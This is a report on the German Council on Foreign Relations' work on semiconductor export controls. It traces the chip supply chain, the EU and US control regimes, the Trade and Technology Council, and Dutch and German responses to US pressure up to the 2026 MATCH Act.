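# DGAP on transatlantic technology cooperation, chip export controls and economic security

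## DGAP and how chip export controls work

The German Council on Foreign Relations (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Auswärtige Politik, DGAP) is a think tank and membership organisation in Berlin that advises politicians, officials and companies on German and European foreign policy. Theodor Steltzer and twenty other figures from politics and business called for its founding in 1955, modelled on Britain's Chatham House. It now has nearly 3,000 members. Since 2021 its researchers have written regularly on technology and the rivalry between the United States and China, particularly on export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The most contested controls cover computer chips and the machines that make them.

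According to DGAP's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), the organisation took in about €8.6 million in 2025. The German Foreign Office gave €2.03 million of that, roughly 24 percent, as institutional support under a resolution of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Project grants brought in 37 percent, and an association of corporate and private supporters another 24 percent. Other federal ministries are also among the large donors, so the state provides more than the institutional grant. Trumpf, a German company whose lasers go into the most advanced chip-making machines, is a member of the supporters' association. It gave at most €50,000, a small part of the budget, but it has a direct commercial interest in what Germany decides about those machines.

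Most of DGAP's work on chips comes from its Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology, which Claudia Schmucker heads. Its researchers include Filip Medunić, who writes on export controls and chip supply, and Valentin Weber and Michael Laha, who write on China and AI. Other teams contribute to the research on geoeconomics, meaning the use of trade, technology, finance and energy policy for strategic ends. DGAP also publishes the journal *Internationale Politik*, which first appeared as *Europa-Archiv* in 1946, before DGAP was founded. DGAP's papers carry a note that they reflect their authors' opinions and not DGAP's. Recommendations on chip exports are therefore the views of researchers such as Medunić or Weber, and not necessarily those of DGAP or the ministry that helps fund it.

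### From design to data centre

Export controls work only where the buyer cannot easily go elsewhere, so their effect depends on who carries out each step of chipmaking. Medunić (2026) traces the supply chain from research to the finished product in *Halbleiter-Lieferketten sicher machen* ("Making semiconductor supply chains secure").

Engineers first lay out a chip's circuits with specialised software, supplied mainly by the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, along with Siemens. Many designers also license ready-made building blocks, such as the processor architecture of the British company Arm, which underlies nearly all mobile phone chips. Some of the best-known chip companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, design chips but own no chip factories.

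A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then turns the design into patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which can take up to 800 steps. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern on it with a lithography machine, removes or adds material where the pattern allows, and repeats the process for the next layer. TSMC in Taiwan leads this business and makes most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's. A packaging company then saws the wafer into single chips, puts them in housings and tests them, and an electronics maker mounts them on circuit boards for cars, phones or servers. Medunić cites an industry estimate that the average chip travels two and a half times the Earth's circumference before it reaches its user.

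Some of these steps are much harder to replace than others. Several companies in several countries can package a chip, but only ASML in the Netherlands can build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. ASML relies on two German suppliers. Trumpf makes the laser that strikes droplets of tin to produce the ultraviolet light, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide that light to the wafer. American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron are strong in the other machines a factory needs. The United States dominates design and much of the equipment, but it cannot block access to the whole supply chain alone.

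Medunić's account of the chain contains one error. His overview of companies lists the foundry UMC as Chinese, like SMIC, but UMC is Taiwanese. This matters somewhat because the brief proposes to judge chip suppliers partly by their country.

Training a large AI model means repeating the same kinds of multiplication an enormous number of times, on thousands of chips at once. Developers need the most advanced chips for this because smaller transistors fit more arithmetic onto each chip and use less electricity for each operation. A developer can still train a model on older chips, but needs more of them, more power and more connections between them, which makes the work slower and more expensive.

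The US government met this difficulty soon after it introduced its first broad chip rules for China in October 2022. Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, write that the US Commerce Department found these chips to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Washington tightened the rules a year later. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had already been able to buy the Nvidia H800, the chip on which it trained its R1 model. The episode shows that the effect of export controls depends heavily on which chips a government restricts. It does not show that chips are unimportant to AI, since DeepSeek still used American designs.

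A manufacturer can print finer patterns with an older ASML machine than the machine can print in one pass by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and produces more faulty chips. Because of this technique, governments have argued about ASML's older machines as well as its newest.

### How a European control takes effect

Chips and chip-making machines are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. European controls on such goods start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia, on which arms and dual-use goods to control. All members must agree to add an item to the list, and they can usually do so only once a year. According to Allen and Goldston, an addition can take up to three years even when nobody obstructs it. The founding document also rules out measures against any particular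 state or group of states, which makes Wassenaar poorly suited to a policy aimed at China.

A Wassenaar decision has no legal force of its own. It takes effect in the EU when the European Commission copies the item into Annex I of the EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), the common control list. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within a set period. Once the act is in force, a company anywhere in the EU needs a licence to export the item. The national authorities of the 27 member states, not the Commission, grant or refuse these licences after looking at the goods, the buyer and the intended use.

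Article 9 of the regulation also allows a member state to control items beyond the common list for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Dutch government relied on this article in 2023 when it began to require licences for more of ASML's machines. Under Article 10, other member states may then require their own exporters to get a licence for the same item. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), a law firm's briefing on the regulation, calls these national controls "transmissible".

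Other governments, however, can act on a national control only after the Commission has published it. The Commission published its first collection of national lists on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023), more than two years after the regulation came into force. In DGAP's *Deutschland muss Exportkontrollen strategischer gestalten* (2024) ("Germany must shape export controls more strategically"), a memo written before the US presidential election, Medunić urged the German government to press for more frequent publication. He added that Germany could already apply other member states' controls to German exporters if it notified the companies concerned. He saw such national measures as a stopgap because differing lists leave companies unsure of the rules and put member states without relevant controls in a weaker position when dealing with Washington.

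The EU has updated its common list since Medunić wrote in the memo that Russian obstruction in Wassenaar had left it unable to do so. According to the European Commission (2025), all the member states reported in May 2025 that they had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission based a new list on these commitments, and it took effect that November. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the list put items that Russia had blocked but EU members supported into a separate "500 series"; quantum computers, for example, have the number 4A506. The additions also included equipment for making and testing chips. An update on 20 November 2026 extended the controls on chip-making equipment again, according to *Check your material master* by the software company AEB.

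The solution resembles one Medunić had proposed. He wanted a new group of like-minded countries to agree on a list, the member states to accept it as an international commitment, and the Commission to adopt it by delegated act. The EU took the last two steps without forming the group. It can now update its list despite a Russian veto, but an EU list does not oblige Japan, South Korea or the United States to control the same goods.

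### The American entity list and foreign direct product rule

The US Commerce Department keeps a control list too, and it can add to that list without waiting for Wassenaar. It also has two powers with no real equivalent in the EU.

The US entity list names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy interests. An exporter needs a licence to send them goods that fall under US export law. The Chinese companies on the list include Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura. European authorities can refuse a licence because they distrust the buyer, but generally only when the goods already require one. There are exceptions for goods that may end up in weapons of mass destruction or in certain military uses. Allen and Goldston point out that EU governments have to use sanctions to cut off a named company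 more broadly.

The other power is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made outside the United States. It can apply when a product, or the equipment used to make it, results directly from American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines may therefore need an American licence, even if it never passes through the United States.

A Japanese case shows what can happen without such a rule. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. The companies broke no law, and the chemicals still reached Korean factories.

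American licensing is also stricter in practice. US officials presume they will refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China, so the licence requirement comes close to a ban. A European licence requirement does not necessarily work that way, so two governments can control the same machine and still reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

### A Chinese order for an ASML machine

Suppose a chip factory in China orders a lithography machine from ASML. The machine contains Zeiss optics from Germany, along with parts and chips from the United States.

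The Dutch government has the most direct power over the sale, because ASML exports from the Netherlands. If the order is for an EUV machine, ASML must apply for a licence, which the Dutch authorities can refuse. This is because the common EU list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The wavelength rule does not cover immersion machines, an older type that prints with light of exactly 193 nanometres through a film of water, so the Dutch government needed its own list under Article 9 to stop their sale.

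Germany has no veto over the finished machine, because ASML is the company that sells it to China. Zeiss delivers its optics to ASML in another EU country, and normally needs no export licence to do so. German authorities have a say when something, such as a replacement mirror, goes directly from Germany to China. If the mirror is on the common list, they can refuse the licence. If only the Dutch control it, Germany would first have to follow the Dutch control under Article 10 or introduce its own under Article 9.

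The United States can block American companies from shipping parts to the factory, including ordinary parts if the factory is on the entity list. An American company would also need a licence to help the factory produce advanced chips. Traditionally, American law applied to the complete Dutch machine only if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of its value.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chip-making equipment that contains any American chip. It also counted any chip made with American machines as American. According to Allen and Goldston, that covers effectively every chip in the world, and so practically every modern lithography machine. On its own, the rule would have given Washington a veto over ASML's sales to China, but the department exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which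 had introduced their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, though it might if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

Under the rule as issued in 2024, the Dutch government still decided whether ASML could export the complete machine. But the US Commerce Department can withdraw the exemption without Dutch consent. If it did, ASML would need a licence from each government for the same machine, and either could block the sale.

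## The Trade and Technology Council and the plan for a joint control committee, 2021 to 2022

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which the European Commission and the US government coordinated trade and technology policy, including export controls. The EU proposed it in December 2020, shortly before Joe Biden took office, and leaders from both sides launched it in Brussels in June 2021. Tyson Barker, a former US State Department adviser who became head of DGAP's technology programme in October 2020, did most of the institute's work on the TTC. In 2022 Barker and his colleague David Hagebölling proposed that the TTC or the G7 set up a joint committee to coordinate controls on exports of sensitive technology to countries such as China and Russia.

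### What the TTC was for

According to Brattberg (2024), in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, the EU hoped the Trade and Technology Council would lead to better access to the American market and joint standards for new technologies. The Biden administration mainly wanted to use it to bring the EU closer to the US position on China.

Neither side wanted to try again for a free trade agreement. Talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) had stalled amid public opposition, including a march of 150,000 people in Berlin in 2015. The TTC needed no treaty or parliamentary vote, because officials used powers they already had. In *Rethinking Democratic Tech Governance in the Euro-Atlantic*, a progress report from around early 2023, Barker saw this as an advantage when technology changes quickly, but added that a change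 of political leadership could undo such arrangements just as easily.

The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative co-chaired the TTC with two executive vice-presidents of the Commission. They met roughly every six months. Between meetings, ten working groups dealt with subjects such as technical standards, green technology, supply chains and investment screening. The seventh group handled export controls on dual-use goods.

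The Commission also set four limits on the TTC, according to *TTC Lift-off* (2021), Barker's article on the first meeting in Pittsburgh that September. The TTC would not revive TTIP, negotiate a new agreement on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, interfere with EU digital laws still under negotiation, or become an alliance against China, where Germany in particular had large business interests.

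Barker moderated a DGAP discussion of the Pittsburgh meeting with Alejandro Cainzos and Elīna Melngaile, who advised the two Commission chairs, and Peter Harrell of the White House National Security Council. In the article, Barker called the TTC the beginning of a transatlantic technology alliance but doubted that the EU's members supported it. France had tried to postpone the meeting in anger over a lost submarine contract with Australia, and Germany had tacitly supported France. Barker argued that the Commission could not negotiate with Washington as an equal without the support of both countries.

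### The diagnosis of 2022

Barker first proposed a control committee in his May essay *The Systemic Partnership* (2022). It would be a modern version of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and other communist states during the Cold War. *A German Digital Grand Strategy* (2022), a DGAP report by Barker and Hagebölling, repeated the idea in November. They wrote the report after a year of discussions with a 38-member working group and made 48 recommendations to the German government. They argued that Germany could not keep an equal distance from the United States and China, and should work with Washington first.

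Barker and Hagebölling's chapter on economic security starts with the weaknesses of the Wassenaar Arrangement. No member can veto another member's export licence, and members share information only if they choose to. The arrangement refers to "states of concern" without defining the term or naming any country that should be denied technology. Its broad membership, which includes Russia, also makes joint action hard. Barker and Hagebölling also thought the controls lagged behind the software, computing power and chip-making know-how that governments could use for surveillance or war.

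COCOM had been stricter, since its members could block one another's exports of listed goods. But Barker and Hagebölling acknowledge in a footnote that it worked under unusually good conditions. The allies faced a single threat, the United States clearly led them, and they controlled a small set of technologies fairly easy to identify and monitor. Hardly any of this applied to China in 2022. European governments disagreed about how much of a threat China posed, and private companies were developing much of the technology for civilian customers. The comparison therefore shows what Wassenaar lacks, but it is weaker evidence that governments could rebuild COCOM.

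The paper also argues that controls work "for only a limited time", because competitors since the Soviet Union built its atomic bomb have caught up through espionage, smuggling and their own research. How long controls work depends partly on the target and the technology. China can draw on a much larger research base than Iran. A country may take years to match a production process that requires huge investment and rare skills, but it can obtain or copy AI and surveillance software more easily. By this reasoning, controls on chip-making machines should remain effective for longer than controls on AI programs.

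Germany's own export controls and investment screening had gaps. Before Germany tightened its rules, the Munich company FinFisher had sold spyware to the governments of Egypt, Ethiopia, Turkey and others, which used it against opposition activists. The number of foreign investments that German ministries had to screen had more than tripled since reforms in 2020, and the ministries often did not work closely together. An EU platform meant to let national licensing authorities see one another's decisions had only four users: Italy, Latvia, Romania and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The German government's new digital strategy did not mention export controls or investment screening.

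### The American chip rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, a month before the report came out, the US Commerce Department issued its first broad chip controls on China. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or to supply equipment to Chinese factories making advanced chips, such as processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and newer. American citizens and companies needed a licence to support those factories even when the goods were not American. The department also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

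Barker and Hagebölling saw this as a change in Washington's aim, from staying about two generations of chips ahead of China to "a maximalist position". They had good grounds for this, since Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had dropped the old approach in a September 2022 speech and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The rules were less sweeping, and older chips and Nvidia's weakened AI chips remained on sale at first. Barker and Hagebölling also overstate the rules when they write that Americans were barred from working on chip-making equipment for the Chinese market. The restriction covered support for certain advanced factories, and the government could license such support.

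They also concluded that Washington would act alone if it had to. In the later progress report, Barker wrote that the White House had paid little attention to affected partners when it drew up the rules, although the rules put pressure on Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Commerce Department then asked the Dutch and Japanese to help restrict the maintenance of chip-making machines in China. The Commission could not join such talks on the EU's behalf because the 27 member states had given it no mandate to discuss export controls on China.

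### The proposed committee

The chapter's main recommendation was a "Multilateral Technology Control Committee", which would start within the TTC or the G7 and could later admit other democracies such as Australia and New Zealand. Its members would share information and agree on recommendations for exports and imports of critical technology, investment screening, trustworthy suppliers and the protection of research. They would look especially at imports of AI surveillance equipment for cities, and could also coordinate restrictions on spyware companies such as Israel's NSO.

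The proposed committee would have had a much wider remit than COCOM but weaker powers. Barker and Hagebölling criticise Wassenaar because its members cannot veto one another's licences, but their detailed recommendation gives the new committee no veto either. Governments would have found a committee without a veto easier to accept, but a member could still have approved an export that others opposed.

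The chapter is inconsistent about who should hold the strongest powers. Its opening summary proposes that the committee be able to deny foreign buyers German technology through its own entity list and foreign direct product rule, but its closing recommendations propose these instruments "for Germany". The German edition, *Deutschlands wirtschaftliche Sicherheit und Technologie* (2022), has the same inconsistency, so this is not a translation error.

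Suppose a Chinese military laboratory wants to buy German lasers. With a national list, Berlin could name the laboratory and require a licence for every German sale to it, but the laboratory might then buy from Japan, and China might retaliate against Germany alone. With a committee list, all members could refuse together, but Germany would have to let other governments, including the American one, help decide what German companies may sell. The chapter does not explain how Germany would agree to this, or how either list would fit with EU law, which normally requires sanctions to restrict sales to a named buyer.

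A German direct product rule would also need technology that foreign manufacturers cannot replace. Barker and Hagebölling concede that most of Europe's strongest positions lie outside Germany, but they count Zeiss, Trumpf and Jenoptik among the five main suppliers of advanced components to ASML. They also expect that Germany may gain similar positions in quantum technology and biotechnology. In principle, such a rule could have let Germany control another EU country's exports, since it could have covered Dutch machines containing German optics. The United States claims similar control over machines containing American chips.

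Neither proposed host included all the countries that mattered most for chips. The TTC did not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The G7 includes Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan, and the Netherlands has no seat of its own there. Barker and Hagebölling partly addressed this by separately recommending that the EU join the emerging "Chip 4" cooperation among the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but they did not explain how that cooperation would connect to the committee.

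The chapter also recommended that Germany consider reviewing its companies' investments in authoritarian states and that it extend security checks on suppliers beyond 5G mobile networks. Huawei was on course to provide up to 60 percent of the equipment in Germany's 5G networks.

### Russia, China and the end of the ministerial meetings

The best evidence for the committee came from the controls on Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to all of Russia, having previously used it against particular companies such as Huawei. American and European officials worked out exemptions for businesses in EU countries. The export control group had built the necessary contacts before the war. In May 2022 Barker estimated that a process that could have taken six weeks had taken about ten days. The later progress report put the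 time saved at six to eight weeks, which does not match Barker's estimate, but Brattberg also credits the TTC with a swift response.

The controls came quickly but had gaps. Barker wrote that they had "crippled" Russia's access to chips, yet Western chips kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones, often after passing through traders in third countries. The EU and the United States also agreed on the threat, as COCOM's members had, so the case shows that the TTC could speed up cooperation between governments that already wanted the same thing.

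The United States and the EU did not agree in the same way on China. The TTC's joint statement of December 2022 was the first to name China as a subject of "coordinated action", but the passage concerned supply chains, dependencies and economic coercion. Brattberg finds that the TTC helped the two sides align their approaches to investment screening and dual-use exports. It also set up an early-warning system for chip shortages and an exchange of information on subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*. The two sides activated the warning system after China's 2023 restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. None of this amounted to a common policy on which chips or machines China could buy.

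The results on trade were even poorer. In the Chatham House paper *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, Schneider-Petsinger (2022) warned that new disputes could overshadow the forum, which had kept contentious issues off its agenda. The largest dispute was over the Inflation Reduction Act, a US law of August 2022 with green industry subsidies that many Europeans considered discriminatory. The two sides set up a separate task force to address it. They did not reach agreements on steel or critical minerals.

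Opinions of the TTC depend partly on what each observer expected of it. In early 2024, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) credited it with reviving a common purpose, first against Russia and then in agreeing to reduce risks from China without cutting economic ties. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *A stronger partner* found "modest but tangible results" and attributed the lack of progress on trade mostly to American unwillingness to bargain. Claude Barfield of the American Enterprise Institute was more sceptical and titled a February 2024 post *The Trade and Technology Council: RIP?* Businesses complained that they had little influence on the working groups. Barker's favourable view carries some weight because it came with detailed criticism, for example of the pressure to produce announcements every six months. But he had worked for the US government and, according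 to the Atlantic Council, returned to the State Department in 2023.

The sixth and last ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke there of "growing alignment", as Euronews reported in *China's shadow loomed over sixth EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2024), but officials already doubted that the forum would survive a second Trump presidency. In March 2025, two months into that presidency, the next meeting was already overdue, and the Polish Institute of International Affairs predicted in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that Washington would ignore the TTC rather than abolish it.

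The forum appears to have ended this way. The EU and the United States negotiated their 2025 tariff deal outside it, and the EU adopted the necessary rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). That November, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined a regular Council meeting by video to discuss transatlantic trade with EU trade ministers. The EU still uses the format with India, and the EU-India Trade and Technology Council met for the third time in July 2026, the news agency ANI reported. Neither the TTC nor the G7 set up the control committee, and Medunić's similar idea of 2024 was not carried out either.

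## Chip exports to China and the Dutch and German positions, 2023 to 2026

Companies in the Netherlands and Germany build the lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers want, but the two governments joined the American controls at different speeds. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales in 2023 and widened the restrictions twice. Germany extended its national control list in July 2024, adding items such as quantum computers. That month, Filip Medunić of DGAP urged Berlin to help write the next controls, because Washington would otherwise regulate German trade with China on its own. By December 2026 both governments were opposing an American bill that would impose similar unilateral controls on ASML and its suppliers.

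### The Dutch controls

On 27 January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on limiting exports of chip-making machines to China, but they published no text. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government would require export licences for more machines, and the rule took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's newer immersion machines, from the model NXT:2000i upwards, and some equipment that deposits thin layers of material on a wafer. The rule names no country, but few doubted that it was aimed at China.

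Chinese chipmakers had more than seven months to buy machines before the rule applied, and they could still buy older models afterwards. China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024. ASML put this down to a backlog of earlier orders, but fear of further controls probably contributed.

Two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, soon became a problem between the governments. In October 2023 Washington applied its own licence requirement to shipments of them to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML had to ask the US Commerce Department for permission to export a Dutch machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control over the licences, but only by adopting the restriction Washington had already imposed on both models. It extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

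The Netherlands also proposed more cooperation on export controls within the EU. It had good reason to, since a government that acts under a national list has to deal with Washington and Beijing on its own.

### Germany's suppliers and its exposure to China

Germany's leverage comes mostly from Zeiss and Trumpf. This leverage is more political than legal, because Germany has no veto over ASML's finished machines but can choose whether to back what the Dutch do.

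Germany also has much to lose in China. Tordoir and Vallée (2024), the second of whom worked at DGAP, described China as Germany's most important trade relationship and warned that imports, exports and investments all exposed the country to Chinese pressure. They thought Germany needed to upgrade its tools, including export controls. The government had published its first China strategy in July 2023. Misha Lu, writing in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, called it a critical first step but found that Germany still lacked a complete account of its national security.

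In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were pressing allies, including Germany, to tighten their chip controls. By that summer, Japan, Canada, the Netherlands, Spain, France and Italy had introduced national controls on advanced technology. German chip companies depend heavily on American technology, so American officials could also put pressure on them directly.

Germany's own additional export controls took effect on 23 July 2024. According to *Germany expands export controls on emerging technologies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Noerr, the newly controlled items included quantum computers, cryogenic refrigeration units and parametric signal amplifiers, which strengthen very faint signals. These three items matter chiefly for quantum technology, and controlling them did little to settle the argument over chip-making machines.

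### Medunić's case for helping to write the controls

Medunić wrote his DGAP memo while Joe Biden was still running for re-election. Because both American parties agreed on the rivalry with China, he expected more export controls whoever won. These would cover more types of chips and machines, the maintenance of machines already sold, and AI products such as language models and cloud services. Washington needs its allies to join in and wants to keep foreign competitors from taking the sales that American companies give up.

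Medunić infers from this that Germany cannot protect its companies by staying out, because Washington could extend its own rules to them or impose sanctions on them. He argues that Germany need not follow the United States in every respect, but should help shape the controls on the most sensitive technologies and persuade its European partners to join it.

Medunić's argument holds only if Germany can influence Washington's decisions, and his two election scenarios differ on this. He expected a re-elected Biden to consult allies more and to reward them with fewer licence requirements, as Washington had done for Australia and Britain under their AUKUS defence pact. He expected Donald Trump to push in the same direction with much more force. Trump might withdraw licences from countries that did not follow him and punish German companies, forcing Berlin to choose between a company and its relations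 with Washington. The case for German influence is therefore much stronger in the Biden scenario than in the Trump scenario, and Trump won the election.

The first of Medunić's three proposals was that Germany adopt national controls step by step as a stopgap. If enough EU members took similar measures, they would have a basis for an arrangement that included the United States.

Medunić's second proposal was to make fuller use of the existing EU regulation. The Commission had presented options for changing it in January 2024, but in May the member states signalled that they did not want to centralise more powers for the time being. Medunić wanted national lists published more often, and he wanted governments to tell the Commission and one another about every control they adopt from another member's list. They had been doing so only when they considered it helpful. The Council's working party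 on dual-use goods could agree on this informally, without a new law.

Medunić's most ambitious proposal was "GECC 2.0", a new international group built on the Global Export Control Coalition, through which the United States and its partners coordinate their controls on Russia. Members would agree on a short list of advanced technologies and keep trading them freely among themselves. The EU could arrange this with a general export authorisation, which spares exporters from applying for permission for each sale.

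Exports to other countries would depend less on lists of banned companies and more on licences with conditions. For example, a German company could ship a listed cooling unit for quantum computers to a laboratory in Japan under the general authorisation, but would need a licence to ship it to a Chinese laboratory. The licence might require proof of civilian use, and Germany could withdraw it if the laboratory passed the unit to the military. Members could help one another with these checks.

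The coalition would have been a better starting point than the Trade and Technology Council or the G7, because it includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. But its members, like those of the TTC, agreed much less about China than about Russia. Medunić also wanted to include India, which had not joined the controls on Russia. A short list suits Germany better than it suits Washington, which Medunić says wants the largest possible lead in computing, biotechnology and green technology.

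### The advice of February 2025

Medunić returned to the subject shortly after Trump took office, in DGAP's *Economic Security in Times of Geopolitical Tension* (2025). Trump had just ordered a review of export controls, including ways to reward or compel other countries to adopt them. Medunić expected this to affect the German optics industry in particular. He also expected China to use incentives and pressure to keep Germany from following Washington. Exports came to more than 40 percent of Germany's economic output in 2023, the highest share in the G7, so losing either the American or the Chinese market would be hard on its economy.

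He now put more weight on Europe. He argued that Germany, which had recently amended its own list, should lead the coordination of national lists, up to and including a joint European list for future technologies, and press for an evaluation of the EU regulation that year. Germany should also stay open to closer coordination with Washington and make its own proposals, in consultation with partners such as Japan. It should not abandon the existing international forums.

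The 2025 and 2026 updates of its common list have since brought the EU fairly close to what he wanted, but the part involving Washington proved much harder.

### Trump's chip policy and the forecast

Biden's last major chip measure was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which set out how many advanced AI chips each country could import. China and other countries under American arms embargoes still could not buy them. Eighteen close allies, including Germany and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. Most other countries were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years unless they or their companies obtained special status. This group included 17 EU members, such as Poland and Austria. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed AI models, much as Medunić had predicted.

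In February 2025, Medunić mentioned the AI diffusion rule as a sign that the world was splitting into separate economic and regulatory spheres. The rule also split the EU's single market. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. One of the administration's objections was that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. The rule lasted four months, so Germany would have gained little by aligning with it.

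Trump then went back and forth on sales to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent. A year later, the US government was still approving H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026).

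One reason for the concessions was China's hold on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making machines. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the entity list to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list. China responded in October with broad export controls on rare earths, which could also apply to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year.

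Medunić's forecast of "maximum pressure, same direction" was wrong about the first year of Trump's second term. He expected the Commerce Department to focus more on restricting exports than on enabling them, but it approved exports of better chips in return for money. The forecast was reasonable when he made it, given Trump's first-term campaign against Huawei and the views of Trump's former officials. It fits the events of late 2026 better, although the pressure on allies has come mainly from Congress.

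### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, US senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in written answers in May that the bill would instruct the US government to get its allies to adopt the same controls on important chip-making equipment and components (Sjoerdsma 2026). Exporters would need a licence for every sale of such goods to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern, and governments would refuse applications by default. Similar limits would apply to servicing advanced machines that certain customers already own.

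If the allies did not comply in time, Washington could restrict their exports under American law. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) puts the deadline at 150 days. The maintenance clause could hurt Chinese factories more quickly than a ban on new machines, because the many immersion machines they have already bought need spare parts and regular servicing by the manufacturer.

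In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other bills on China to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the MATCH Act still looked unlikely to pass until November, when new details emerged about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore. In response, the Commerce Department moved to block Chinese AI companies from using data centres abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three bills to the defence package. The MATCH Act had not become law as of 4 December, but it now has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

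The Dutch position hardened over the same months. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns but rejected laws that reach into other countries, and he would not speculate about European countermeasures. On 26 November he promised to do everything possible to stop the MATCH Act, and to keep it from taking effect if it passed, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He objected in particular that the bill covers technology that cannot be used to make AI chips. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that Sjoerdsma was working with Germany, France and the Commission and now considered countermeasures possible.

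Four days later, at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua and Ma's newspaper, the *Global Times*, are Chinese state media with an interest in stressing disagreement among Western countries, but here they relay reports by Politico and Reuters. The bill covers components as well as machines, so it could affect Zeiss and Trumpf directly. Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European companies.

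The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said at the meeting that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". His claim does not really answer the bill's supporters, who want to end sales and maintenance that are still legal. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense*, 2026). Two days later he announced that the cabinet would follow parliament in writing to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

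### Whether Europe should align

Lost sales are the most immediate argument against following Washington. A member of the Dutch parliament, in a question to Sjoerdsma, put China's share of ASML's revenue at 33 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. The company could probably survive losing its Chinese sales, since demand for AI chips has filled its order books elsewhere, but its research depends on its income. *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, a paper from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, warns that tight American controls could reduce economies of scale and let Chinese competitors take over markets with lower prices.

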